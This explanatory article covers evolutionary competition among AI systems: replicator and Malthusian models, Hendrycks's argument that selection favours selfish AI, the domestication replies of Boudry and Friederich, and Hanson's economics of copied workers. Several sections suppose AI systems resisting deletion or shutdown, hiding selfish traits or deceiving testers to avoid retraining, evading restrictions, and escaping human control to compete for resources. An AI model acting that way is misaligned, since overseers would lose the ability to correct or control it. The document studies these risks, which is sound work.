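# Evolutionary competition among AI systems for resources: copying, centralisation and Malthusian risk

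## Copies, selection and the Malthusian limit

In evolutionary competition among AI systems, some systems become common and others disappear because they gain working copies at different rates. AI systems are software, so they are easy to copy, but every running copy needs processors and electricity, which are in limited supply. Writers on AI risk ask whether competition for these resources would favour systems that spread at the expense of human interests. They also disagree about whether it would end with one system or organisation in control, or with an enormous number of copies that each have very few resources. The concepts come from evolutionary biology and the economics of population.

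### What there is to copy

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts until the program gives useful output. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can make copies that work exactly as the original does. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and a developer can run as many at once as the hardware allows. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a report by OpenAI that it had roughly 10,000 agents working simultaneously on one mathematical problem in September 2026.

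An agent here is a model set up to carry out tasks over many steps. Besides its weights, it has some small text files: a prompt with its standing instructions, notes that serve as memory, and descriptions of the tools it may use. These files take up almost no space, and changing them can alter what the agent does without changing the weights. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, a 2026 experiment, prompts were the part that evolved. Some agents already edit these files themselves, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that the major laboratories are investing heavily in agents that refine their own prompts, strategies and memory. Two agents with identical weights can therefore differ in ways that their copies inherit.

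Even a small language model takes far more computation to train than to copy. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) puts the computation for this on the order of 10²³ arithmetic operations, far beyond the budget of a hobbyist or a small research group. The finished file is little more than a gigabyte, and a computer copies it in seconds. Running the model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the same amount of computation used in training would let it write something like a hundred trillion tokens. A developer who has just trained a model therefore already has the hardware to run a large population of instances. After training, nearly all the resources a copy needs go to keeping it running.

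### Copying and evolving

A population of exact copies can grow without evolving. Evolution by natural selection requires members of the population to vary in a trait that affects how many copies they leave. Copies must also inherit the variation, so that each resembles its own original more than it resembles the rest of the population. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, observe that Darwin's logic seems to apply to any entities with these features, whatever they are made of.

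In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the three conditions to AI agents and argues that selection will favour selfish systems. Agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers adapt new versions from old ones, and agents can store and pass on information. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace the others. Programs need not want to reproduce for this to happen, as Lo and Zhao also stress, because any behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common.

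Fitness, the measure of success, is the rate at which a variant leaves working copies that can themselves replicate. The copies' ability to replicate matters because selecting for speed alone can end a population. In one of Hintze's experiments, tiny language models trained their own successors, and the program picked each generation's parents only by copying speed. The fastest was a broken mutant that barely trained its offspring. It took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17, but its offspring could not replicate, and the population ended in generation 18.

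Hintze also draws the line between copying and evolving more sharply than most writers on self-copying AI. A system that copies its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because the copy is perfect. There are ways to let variation in, and each has a price:

- A model can write out the program and data that train its successor. Its writing errors then act as mutations, but every generation needs a training run.
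- A program can copy the weights and change some of them at random. This costs no more than a file copy, but most of the changes that have any effect break the copying program.
- A model can copy its weights and fine-tune the copy, that is, train it a little further, on a body of text that the lineage inherits and alters. The price is one fine-tuning run per copy. Hintze did not test this, and regards it as the route that remains for large models.

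This kind of evolution can also stop itself. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, Hintze found that nearly every surviving member had evolved to disable the line of code that altered the weights, so the copies were exact from then on. Hintze takes this as a reason to think the evolution of self-copying models may limit itself.

That evidence covers only tiny programs left to copy themselves. In today's AI industry, people supply the variation. Laboratories train new versions, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them. So a lineage, meaning a model and the copies and modified versions descended from it, can vary a good deal even though each file copy is perfect.

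### The replicator equation

Suppose a variant makes up a share *x* of the population. Let *w* be the factor by which the variant multiplies in one period, and *W* the average factor for the whole population. The variant's share in the next period, *x′*, is then

x′ = x · w / W

The replicator equation multiplies a variant's share by the ratio of its own growth factor to the average growth factor. Mathematicians more often write it for continuous time, as dx/dt = x (f − F), where *x* is the variant's share, *f* its growth rate and *F* the average growth rate. In both forms, a variant gains share as long as it outgrows the average, whether the total population is growing, steady or shrinking.

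Suppose a variant starts at 1% of the population and grows 12% per period, while the rest grows 10%. In the first period the whole population grows by a factor of 0.01 × 1.12 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.1002, so the variant's share rises only to 0.01 × 1.12 / 1.1002, or about 1.018%. But the ratio of the variant to the rest, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by the same factor of 1.12/1.10 every period. The variant reaches half the population when that ratio has risen 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10), or about 255 periods. Its share is about 6% after 100 periods, 27% after 200 and 99% after 500.

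How fast this happens depends on the length of a period. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which they put at three months to a year. If a period is one generation, the variant takes 64 to 255 years to reach half, so a two-point advantage matters little in practice. If a period is a day, it takes less than nine months. The size of the advantage matters just as much. A variant that grows 50% per period, against 10% for the rest, goes from 1% to half in about 15 periods.

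The equation also simplifies real populations. It describes averages, but a rare variant can die out by chance before it becomes common enough for the average to be a good guide. In the Moran model, where one member duplicates and another disappears at each step so that the population stays the same size, a single copy with the advantage of the first example takes over only about 1.8% of the time. A hundred such copies in a population of 10,000 take over about 84% of the time. Fitness may also depend on how common a variant already is, as when a trading strategy is profitable only while few others use it. The equation's only input is growth rates, so a variant that helps people and a variant that harms them follow the same curve if they grow equally fast.

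### The ceiling

By the time the variant in the example makes up half the population, the population would be about 70 billion times its original size. No supply of chips grows that fast, so population growth would have to slow before then.

If the available hardware provides *R* units of compute and each instance needs *s* units to keep running, the hardware can support at most K = R/s instances. A common model of growth under this limit is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where *N* is the number of instances and *r* is the growth rate when compute is plentiful. While *N* is much smaller than *K*, the population grows almost exponentially. As *N* approaches *K*, the factor (1 − N/K) approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. Each instance then gets only the compute it needs to keep running.

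The Malthusian limit is named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth would keep consuming the gains from better harvests. Much the same argument applies to copies of AI systems. Suppose there is enough hardware to keep a million instances barely running, and a population of 10,000 instances grows by 10% per period. If nothing slowed its growth, the population would reach a million in about 48 periods. Doubling the hardware would allow only about seven more periods of growth, after which there would be two million instances, each as short of compute as before.

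Selection continues at the ceiling. If the shortage removes the same fraction of every variant in each period, the ratio of 1.12 to 1.10 doesn't change and the shares shift at the same pace as before. But one variant can now grow in number only if another shrinks. When the two variants in the example are equally common, the slower one shrinks by about 0.9% per period. Instances that can run on less than *s* also gain a new advantage, because they still have compute left for copying when the others have none. Any use of compute that doesn't help an instance keep running or make copies becomes a handicap. Economists apply a similar idea to AI workers, arguing that competition among copies pushes pay down to the cost of running them.

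A population reaches the Malthusian limit only if it grows faster than its resources do and nobody stops it. Human populations are slow to grow when resources become plentiful, because raising a child takes about twenty years, and over the past two centuries output has grown faster than population in much of the world. AI populations can grow with almost no delay, because new instances can fill idle hardware as fast as someone can start them. But if an owner runs only a thousand instances on hardware that could hold a million, the population stays well below its limit until the owner decides to run more or loses control of the machines.

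### Who does the selecting

Some variants grow faster than others, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. At present people mostly set those pressures and control reproduction. Users and companies pick the models they prefer, so a model spreads by being useful, cheap or agreeable, or by seeming so. Harris similarly argues in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems get computing resources and hence which lineages grow.

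Competition between firms works differently because it can produce a population of AI systems that no manager wanted, even though people still make every decision. A firm with a cheaper or faster AI system can undercut its rivals and spend the proceeds on more compute for the same system. A firm that holds back loses customers. Lo and Zhao model this as the "yield" of an instance, which is the number of further instances that its revenue and the attention it attracts can support in one cycle.

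If a system can find hardware, install itself there and keep running without help, people no longer play any part in its copying. Selection would then favour whatever keeps copies running, including avoiding deletion. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), an article by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry grant in their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the self-copying seen so far is not a result of evolution, but they think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. Market competition fits neither label well, since humans control each act of copying but nobody has chosen the criterion. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find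 the distinction useful but object that regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. He thought machines would still come to dominate, but would probably treat people kindly because they depended on people for feeding, repair and reproduction. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, also discussed machine evolution, with computer viruses as their example. Viruses already formed lineages, but they evolved mainly through the programmers who rewrote them, since random changes to their code were almost always destructive. Farmer and Belin expected economic incentives to bring about artificial organisms within fifty to a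 hundred years. Humans would at first redesign these organisms for commercial ends, but the organisms could later take control of their own design. They would evolve very fast because their evolution would be partly Lamarckian, meaning that improvements acquired in one generation would pass directly to the next. Farmer and Belin thought that competition with humans might follow.

### One entity or many

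A lineage that keeps its advantage approaches 100% of the population, but this does not necessarily put one AI system in charge. Copies of one model can work for rival owners or compete with each other for compute, and new variants keep appearing. A single power emerges only if some group acts together and can stop challengers. Philosophers call the result a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Otherwise several independent powers go on competing, and it is unclear whether their copying carries the population to the Malthusian limit.

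Control by a single power or competition among many would be catastrophic if it killed people on a very large scale or permanently took away their say over their own future. Whether a single power would do this depends on its aims and on whether anyone could still correct it. A well-disposed one could prevent a Malthusian outcome by limiting how many copies run. With many powers, the number of copies alone does little to determine whether the outcome is catastrophic. For example, a billion instances could form a very large industry that people still control, if they own the machines and can switch them off.

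The second case is dangerous because data centres use electricity, land and water that people also need. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on the work of Müller and colleagues, concludes that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. This follows if the copying escapes human control, if nothing else holds the population below its ceiling, and if the copies can take resources that people are trying to keep. The conclusion also needs an answer to Butler's point about dependence, since machines that still relied on people to build their chips and repair their power lines would destroy their own means of reproduction by taking what those people need to survive.

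## The argument that selection favours selfish AI, and the reply from domestication

AI systems could evolve without becoming a danger to anyone. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks tries to show that they probably would become one. His argument has two premises:

1. Competition among companies and among militaries makes natural selection a main force in AI development, so the intentions of developers matter less over time.
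2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the special conditions that sometimes produce altruism will not hold between AI systems and people.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish. Even if some developers build systems that put people first, he expects less altruistic systems from other developers to outcompete them.

### Competition as the selecting force

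The first premise is that competitive pressure leads people to hand more and more control to AI systems. Hendrycks describes companies that hand their advertising to AI systems. People check the work carefully at first, but after months without needing to correct anything they stop, because checking costs money. Later the companies give the systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and control over other AI systems. Rivals that keep people involved at every step are slower and more expensive, so they lose customers.

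The rules that companies set can loosen in the same way. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit profitable crimes it expects to get away with. As long as it judges the risk well, it will earn at least as much. In Hendrycks's military example, commanders may well give AI weapons more autonomy if they believe that doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control but that holding back means certain defeat.

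In an appendix, Hendrycks rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection here, even though people make all these decisions. If managers pick the most competitive system because they have to keep up with rivals, he thinks competition is driving the choice. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

His historical evidence is that developers have given up safety properties for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning systems, which learn from data, can do far more, but even their makers cannot fully explain how they work. This history suggests that competition can override something developers value, but it provides little evidence about selfishness, because a system can be opaque and still follow instructions.

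Hendrycks also argues that since AI development meets the basic conditions for selection, the only open question is how intense the selection will be. That depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many variants there are and how hard their makers compete. He suggests that AI systems could go through thousands of changes per hour, but he doesn't estimate how large an advantage selfish variants would have. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn of AI catastrophe for a formal model of how it would happen. His request doesn't refute either premise, but without a model it is hard to tell whether selection would override developers' efforts to steer AI or barely affect them. Researchers have since built models of how AI systems spread through markets, which resolve part of this uncertainty.

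### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do. Selfish behaviour spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others, while altruistic behaviour spreads the information of others. For an AI system, the information is its weights, code or design. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene for sparing those cubs would spread less than a gene for killing them. Lions don't need to understand any of this, and an AI system could likewise behave selfishly without having selfish intentions.

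The definition covers some fairly mild behaviour. Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, or if it helps researchers build better models that are harder to interpret. He also includes systems so charming that their users would be outraged if anyone deleted them. A more extreme example is a system that pretends to share people's aims until it is strong enough to pursue its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a restatement that draws heavily on the earlier paper, describes selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans".

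AI systems can be generous to one another and still count as selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder saves relatives that carry much of the same genetic information, so her sacrifice is selfish at the level of that information, though not at the level of the bee. For the same reason, Hendrycks often describes AI systems as selfish when they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. Such systems need not hoard power or preserve themselves, since they may spread better by giving resources to their offspring.

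This breadth makes the conclusion easier to reach but also less alarming. If the most common AI systems had put many people out of work and made themselves hard to give up, Hendrycks's conclusion would already be true, even though people might still be able to change course. To argue that this would lead to catastrophe, he adds that the systems will be more intelligent than people and could anticipate attempts to control them.

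### Why kinship and reciprocity might leave people out

Evolution has also produced much altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. The second premise therefore requires an explanation of why the mechanisms behind such behaviour would not protect humans from AI.

One mechanism is kin selection, in which a gene spreads by causing its carriers to help relatives that probably carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when

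r · b > c

where *c* is the cost to the helper's fitness, *b* is the benefit to the recipient's fitness and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so an act that costs one unit of fitness has to give a sibling more than two. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) In a mixed population, two exact copies of an AI model have a relatedness of one, and selection favours any help that gives more than it costs. Between a person and an AI system *r* is roughly zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough. Kin selection would therefore lead copies to favour each other over people.

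Reciprocity doesn't require relatedness. If helping means giving up *c* now for a return of *b* with probability *p*, it benefits the helper when *p* · *b* is greater than *c*. People can currently offer AI systems much, including hardware, electricity and continued use. But Hendrycks expects this to end once AI systems are far more capable than humans, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Helping can also benefit the helper by improving its reputation, but AI systems could earn good reputations among themselves while neglecting people.

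Selection between groups has a similar problem. It would favour mixed groups of humans and AI systems over groups of AI systems alone only if the humans contributed something. Competition between groups also tends to make members kind to each other and vicious to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

Hendrycks considers whether more intelligent systems might reason their way to morality. That would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. He thinks all three conditions could hold but would not bet humanity's future on them. A powerful AI system trying to maximise pleasure, for instance, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and that replacing them with AIs would be more efficient.

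The arguments about reciprocity and groups assume that people no longer have anything AI systems need. As long as people build the chips and decide which systems run on them, both mechanisms can favour AI systems that treat people well, or at least appear to.

### Helping others and spreading at the same time

Readers of Hendrycks's paper have objected on online forums that a behaviour can both help others and raise fitness. If a medical model gives good advice, patients benefit and hospitals buy more of it. Most people would say the model was doing good, but it is not altruistic in the biological sense, because helping patients does not reduce its fitness.

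In his appendix, Hendrycks separates these two senses of altruism. He says that he is describing the spread of information, not anyone's wellbeing, and that selfish agents often cooperate because it serves them. But this makes the second premise weaker than it seems. Selection removes behaviour that lowers a lineage's own fitness almost by definition, but that doesn't tell us whether the remaining behaviour harms people. The objection therefore accepts the biology but shows that behaviour that is "selfish" in this sense need not be dangerous. To repair the argument, Hendrycks has to show that AI systems will spread faster by harming or sidelining people than by serving them.

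### More and less Darwinian processes

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the most detailed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, so they think we can infer very little from these conditions about what will evolve.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from few parents, variation is plentiful and mostly comes in small steps, copying is accurate but imperfect, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they make many copies but have no source of variation.

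Boudry and Friederich think AI development also differs from the clear cases. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so a new model can inherit features from many earlier ones, including those of rivals. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, and they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. People decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this last difference the most important, because even random variation has a different outcome when intelligent agents choose among the results.

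Some of the other differences are less reassuring. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when lineages borrow from one another. But bacteria also exchange genes, and this is one of the main ways antibiotic resistance spreads. A trait that helped AI systems avoid deletion could likewise pass between lineages and spread faster than by descent alone.

Their central criticism is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers any process that meets the minimal conditions, including AI development and dog breeding. The narrow sense covers only selection in which nobody is choosing, and this is the kind that tends to produce selfishness. The first premise is plausible in the broad sense and the second in the narrow sense, but the conclusion follows only if both premises use the term in the same sense.

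### AI as a domesticated animal

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance. Breeders do the same with dogs that attack people, by killing them or preventing them from breeding, and over many generations this has made many dogs meek and obedient.

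Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated too, since people would still control their reproduction. They claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

They also object to using "selfish" for every trait that helps an AI system spread. People like floppy ears, so they breed cocker spaniels that have them. That is a simpler explanation than saying the spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears.

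How well breeding works depends on how useful the unwanted trait is and how often people catch it. If a selfish trait multiplies a variant's growth by 1 + *a*, and developers find and remove a fraction *d* of its carriers in each period, the trait gains ground only when

(1 + a)(1 − d) > 1

Developers can stop a selfish trait with a 5% advantage from spreading by removing just under 5% of its carriers per period, but they have to remove a third if the advantage is 50%. Fairly poor detection can therefore be enough when selfishness gives only a small advantage. But developers may not try to remove some of the traits on Hendrycks's list at all. If customers like a charming system that is hard to give up, the removal rate *d* is close to zero, and even a small advantage is enough for the trait to spread.

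A system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would subvert its own domestication, but point out that it would already have to be selfish. Selfishness could evolve this way only if each generation became slightly more selfish and deceptive and developers never responded effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

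This reply is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is less helpful if the first selfish system has another source, such as a flaw in training. Selection could then preserve the versions that best hid their selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could be catastrophic in other ways, but leave aside cases without a gradual build-up because those are not Darwinian.

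### Whether markets reward safety

Competition might still produce AI systems that no individual breeder wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer this part of the first premise by pointing to industries that became safer while companies competed. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the costly settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to erode reactor safety.

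Boudry and Friederich attribute this to strict regulation, liability laws and customers' preference for safety. Hendrycks himself cites aviation as a model for regulating AI, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI companies will face similar pressures to airlines.

AI may be harder to regulate. Boudry and Friederich note that reactor inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while AI can go wrong in many ways. AI systems are also opaque. But they expect a technology with so many uses to face many kinds of tests, and they point out that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but people were still choosing which plants to keep.

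The comparison with airlines has a further weakness. Passengers have a strong reason to avoid unsafe airlines because they could die in a crash. But someone who buys an AI system may benefit from it while other people bear the harm, or the harm may appear only years later. In those cases customers put much less pressure on companies to be safe.

### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding AI under human control will stay as safe as breeding animals has been. They argue that people have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction, but will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but selecting AI systems for programming ability may also make them better at getting around restrictions on what they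 can do.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his May 2026 Quillette article, Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess programs for ability have not made them harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example does show that a system can become more able without becoming ambitious. But a chess program has no information about its operators or the computer it runs on, so getting better at chess gives it no way to resist them. A system that can write software and persuade people could do more damage if something went wrong, even if intelligence alone had not made it ambitious.

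Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and a trait that its developer removed may return because someone else finds it useful. For example, a platform may want its AI to keep users engaged, while a criminal wants one that can evade filters. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, who selected for many different traits. He thinks this variety makes AI systems less likely to converge on selfishness. That is reasonable where buyers want different things, but many companies would like an agent that costs less and needs less supervision, so their choices would favour the same traits.

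The two sides also disagree about how much testing can reveal. In their July 2026 reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model failed once in every ten million runs, 100,000 test runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. In a billion runs of ordinary use, the model would fail about 100 times. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that animal breeders have nearly always had to judge by outward traits too. But every copy of a faulty model has the same fault, so the danger isn't confined to one individual, as it is with a dangerous dog.

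They disagree about whether AI systems have anything to gain from deception. Boudry says that when a moth's markings fool a predator, the genes behind them spread, but that a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deives anyone. He thinks such models only appear deceptive because they have learned from text written by people. But he also argues, in the longer version of his Quillette article, that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If so, propagation does depend on how well a model deceives, because laboratories can respond only to deception they detect, and a model that successfully misleads its testers avoids retraining.

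### When people lose control of the copying

A conditional version of Hendrycks's argument survives all these objections. Boudry and Friederich agree that if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection could make them seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral" and consider it a grave danger. Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, either by accident or because someone releases it deliberately, and he supports banning deliberate releases.

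Müller and colleagues believe some current methods are moving towards this. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a modified version and tests it. Boudry replies that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, so this is still breeding. He seems right about that, though the example also shows that people can automate almost everything except the choice of criterion.

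Müller and colleagues disagree more sharply with Boudry about what feral AI would do. They compare controlling it to treating an infection with antibiotics. Unless the treatment kills every bacterium, the resistant ones survive and multiply, and imperfect controls on AI would similarly favour systems that could evade them. They also think evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

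Boudry's comparisons with computer viruses and parasites are not very reassuring. Most computer viruses cannot evolve without a programmer, as he points out in his paper with Friederich, so surviving them for decades is little evidence that we would survive programs that can. Parasites are also a poor guide to AI systems that no longer need people, because a parasite usually needs living hosts to survive and spread. Boudry himself mentions a closer precedent, in which prehistoric humans drove several large animal species to extinction but survived because they had other food. He answers that the animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. That competition protects people only as long as the domesticated systems are strong enough and remain under human control.

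AI systems that escaped human control might not evolve blindly either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent systems would design their own successors and would have no reason to rely on wasteful trial and error. A formal model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likewise treats evolution directed by the agents themselves as distinct from Darwinian evolution. But planning within each lineage would not stop competition between lineages. If several lineages designed successors and competed for the same hardware, the ones whose plans led to more copies would still become more common.

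## Economic theory of workers that can be copied

AI lineages that compete for hardware have to pay for it, and most would earn the money by working. Economists can therefore study how much copying would occur without assuming that any system wants to spread. Profit-seeking owners will keep adding copies as long as each new copy earns more than it costs to run.

A firm will generally pay a worker no more than the value that worker adds to the firm's output. This added value tends to fall as the number of workers grows, because firms fill the most valuable jobs first. If a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by running another, which lowers the wage slightly. Copying stops when the wage has fallen to the running cost, which is the subsistence wage for an AI worker.

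### A hundred bookkeepers

Suppose copies of an AI system do bookkeeping, and the hourly wage is 10 dollars divided by the square root of the number of copies. Each copy costs 1 dollar an hour to run.

| Copies | Hourly wage | Total wages | Total running cost | Left for the copies' owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 25 | $2.00 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 64 | $1.25 | $80 | $64 | $16 |
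| 100 | $1.00 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The owners as a group would do best with 25 copies. But if many firms can copy the system, each gains by adding copies, because most of the resulting fall in the wage hits its competitors. They stop at 100 copies, because one more would earn slightly less than the dollar it costs to run. At that point, running costs use up all the wages. If better chips cut the running cost to 50 cents, firms would resume copying until there were 400 copies earning 50 cents each.

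A company that controlled the only such system could hold the number of copies at 25 and keep the profit. Even a little competition would remove much of that profit. If two companies owned equally good systems, and each chose its number of copies assuming the other's was fixed, together they would run about 56 copies at a wage of $1.33. Five companies would run a total of 81 copies at $1.11.

This cheap work benefits the owners of whatever else production needs, such as land, buildings and machinery. If the wage equals the value that the last copy adds, the total value of production in the example rises from about $20 an hour with one copy to $200 with a hundred. Half of that goes to wages, and the other half, which grows from $10 to $100, goes to these owners.

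The wages go to the suppliers of chips and electricity. How much these suppliers keep depends on whether they can expand. If there is only enough hardware for 25 copies, the wage stays at $2, but competing firms bid up the rent on the machines by the extra dollar. The copies still earn only what it costs to run them, and the hardware owners collect an additional $25 an hour.

A human bookkeeper who owns no assets gains none of this. Unless customers will pay extra for a person, the human has to accept the same dollar for the same work, which may not cover food and housing. Those costs could rise if demand from data centres pushes up the price of land and electricity. The theory therefore predicts that people who live on wages will lose, while people with enough land or shares could become much richer.

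### Hanson's copied lawyer

The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this argument long before language models existed. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined that scientists would learn to simulate a particular person's brain on a computer before they could design human-level AI from scratch. He called the simulation an upload. It would have the original person's skills and memories, so a copy of a trained lawyer could practise law immediately.

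In his main example, the upload is a contract lawyer who doesn't care either way about having copies of herself. An investor offers to lend a copy the money for its computer, which the copy will repay from its wages. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Other uploads may refuse such offers, but even if only a few accept, they keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will take. Many of the original lawyers then lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers than before, and copies of one person may make up a large fraction of the profession.

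Hanson describes two limits at which copying could stop. The first, a limit of values, is reached when pay is so low that no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making. Copying reaches the second, a limit of subsistence, when copies living any more poorly would produce too little to cover even the cost of that poorer life. He expects the first limit not to last, because uploads who accept hard lives would multiply and their copies would inherit their preferences almost exactly. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such uploads, who are the most likely to repay their loans. Today's AI systems work without pay, so their running cost is the only floor on the price of their work.

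Hanson expects selection over many generations to favour whatever gives a lineage of copies the best long-term financial return, which would not make the copies as poor as possible. A lineage that copied itself too eagerly would run out of money, and one that was too reluctant would fall behind. Leisure that made copies more productive would survive, and selection would remove only the pleasures that cost more than they earned. Selection would also favour copies that saw being switched off as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening, because they could accept risky jobs that other copies would refuse.

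Hanson thought nearly everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. People who owned shares in the firms lending to uploads could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". For this to happen, people would have to diversify before their wages fell, perhaps by exchanging part of their future earnings for investments, and courts would have to enforce the loans. To help people who failed to prepare, he preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning copying. He conceded that governments often miss chances to make everyone better off through such transfers.

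### Growth with machine workers

Seven years later Hanson put machine workers into a standard model of economic growth. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), output depends on four things:

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

Here *Y* is output, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labour, *K* capital such as factories and education, and *M* ordinary computers. The exponents show how much output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

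Machines that can replace workers are at first too expensive to build. Meanwhile, human wages rise with output per person, which ordinary computers increase by making workers more productive. As computers get cheaper, building the machines eventually becomes profitable. Investors then keep building them until a machine worker earns just enough to give the normal return on its price. From then on, wages for both humans and machines fall as fast as the price of computers.

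The growth rate of output in this model is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *h* that of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 0.347. Before machines replace workers, growth is

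(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043

or 4.3% a year, so that output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards labour is something that factories make, and it gets cheaper as fast as computers do. Its exponent moves from α to γ, which becomes 0.27:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

In this model, output grows at 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. But the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per worker halves every two years, a Malthusian result despite the rapid growth. Wages could fall below what a human needs to live on, while people who kept a constant share of the world's capital would see their incomes grow as fast as output.

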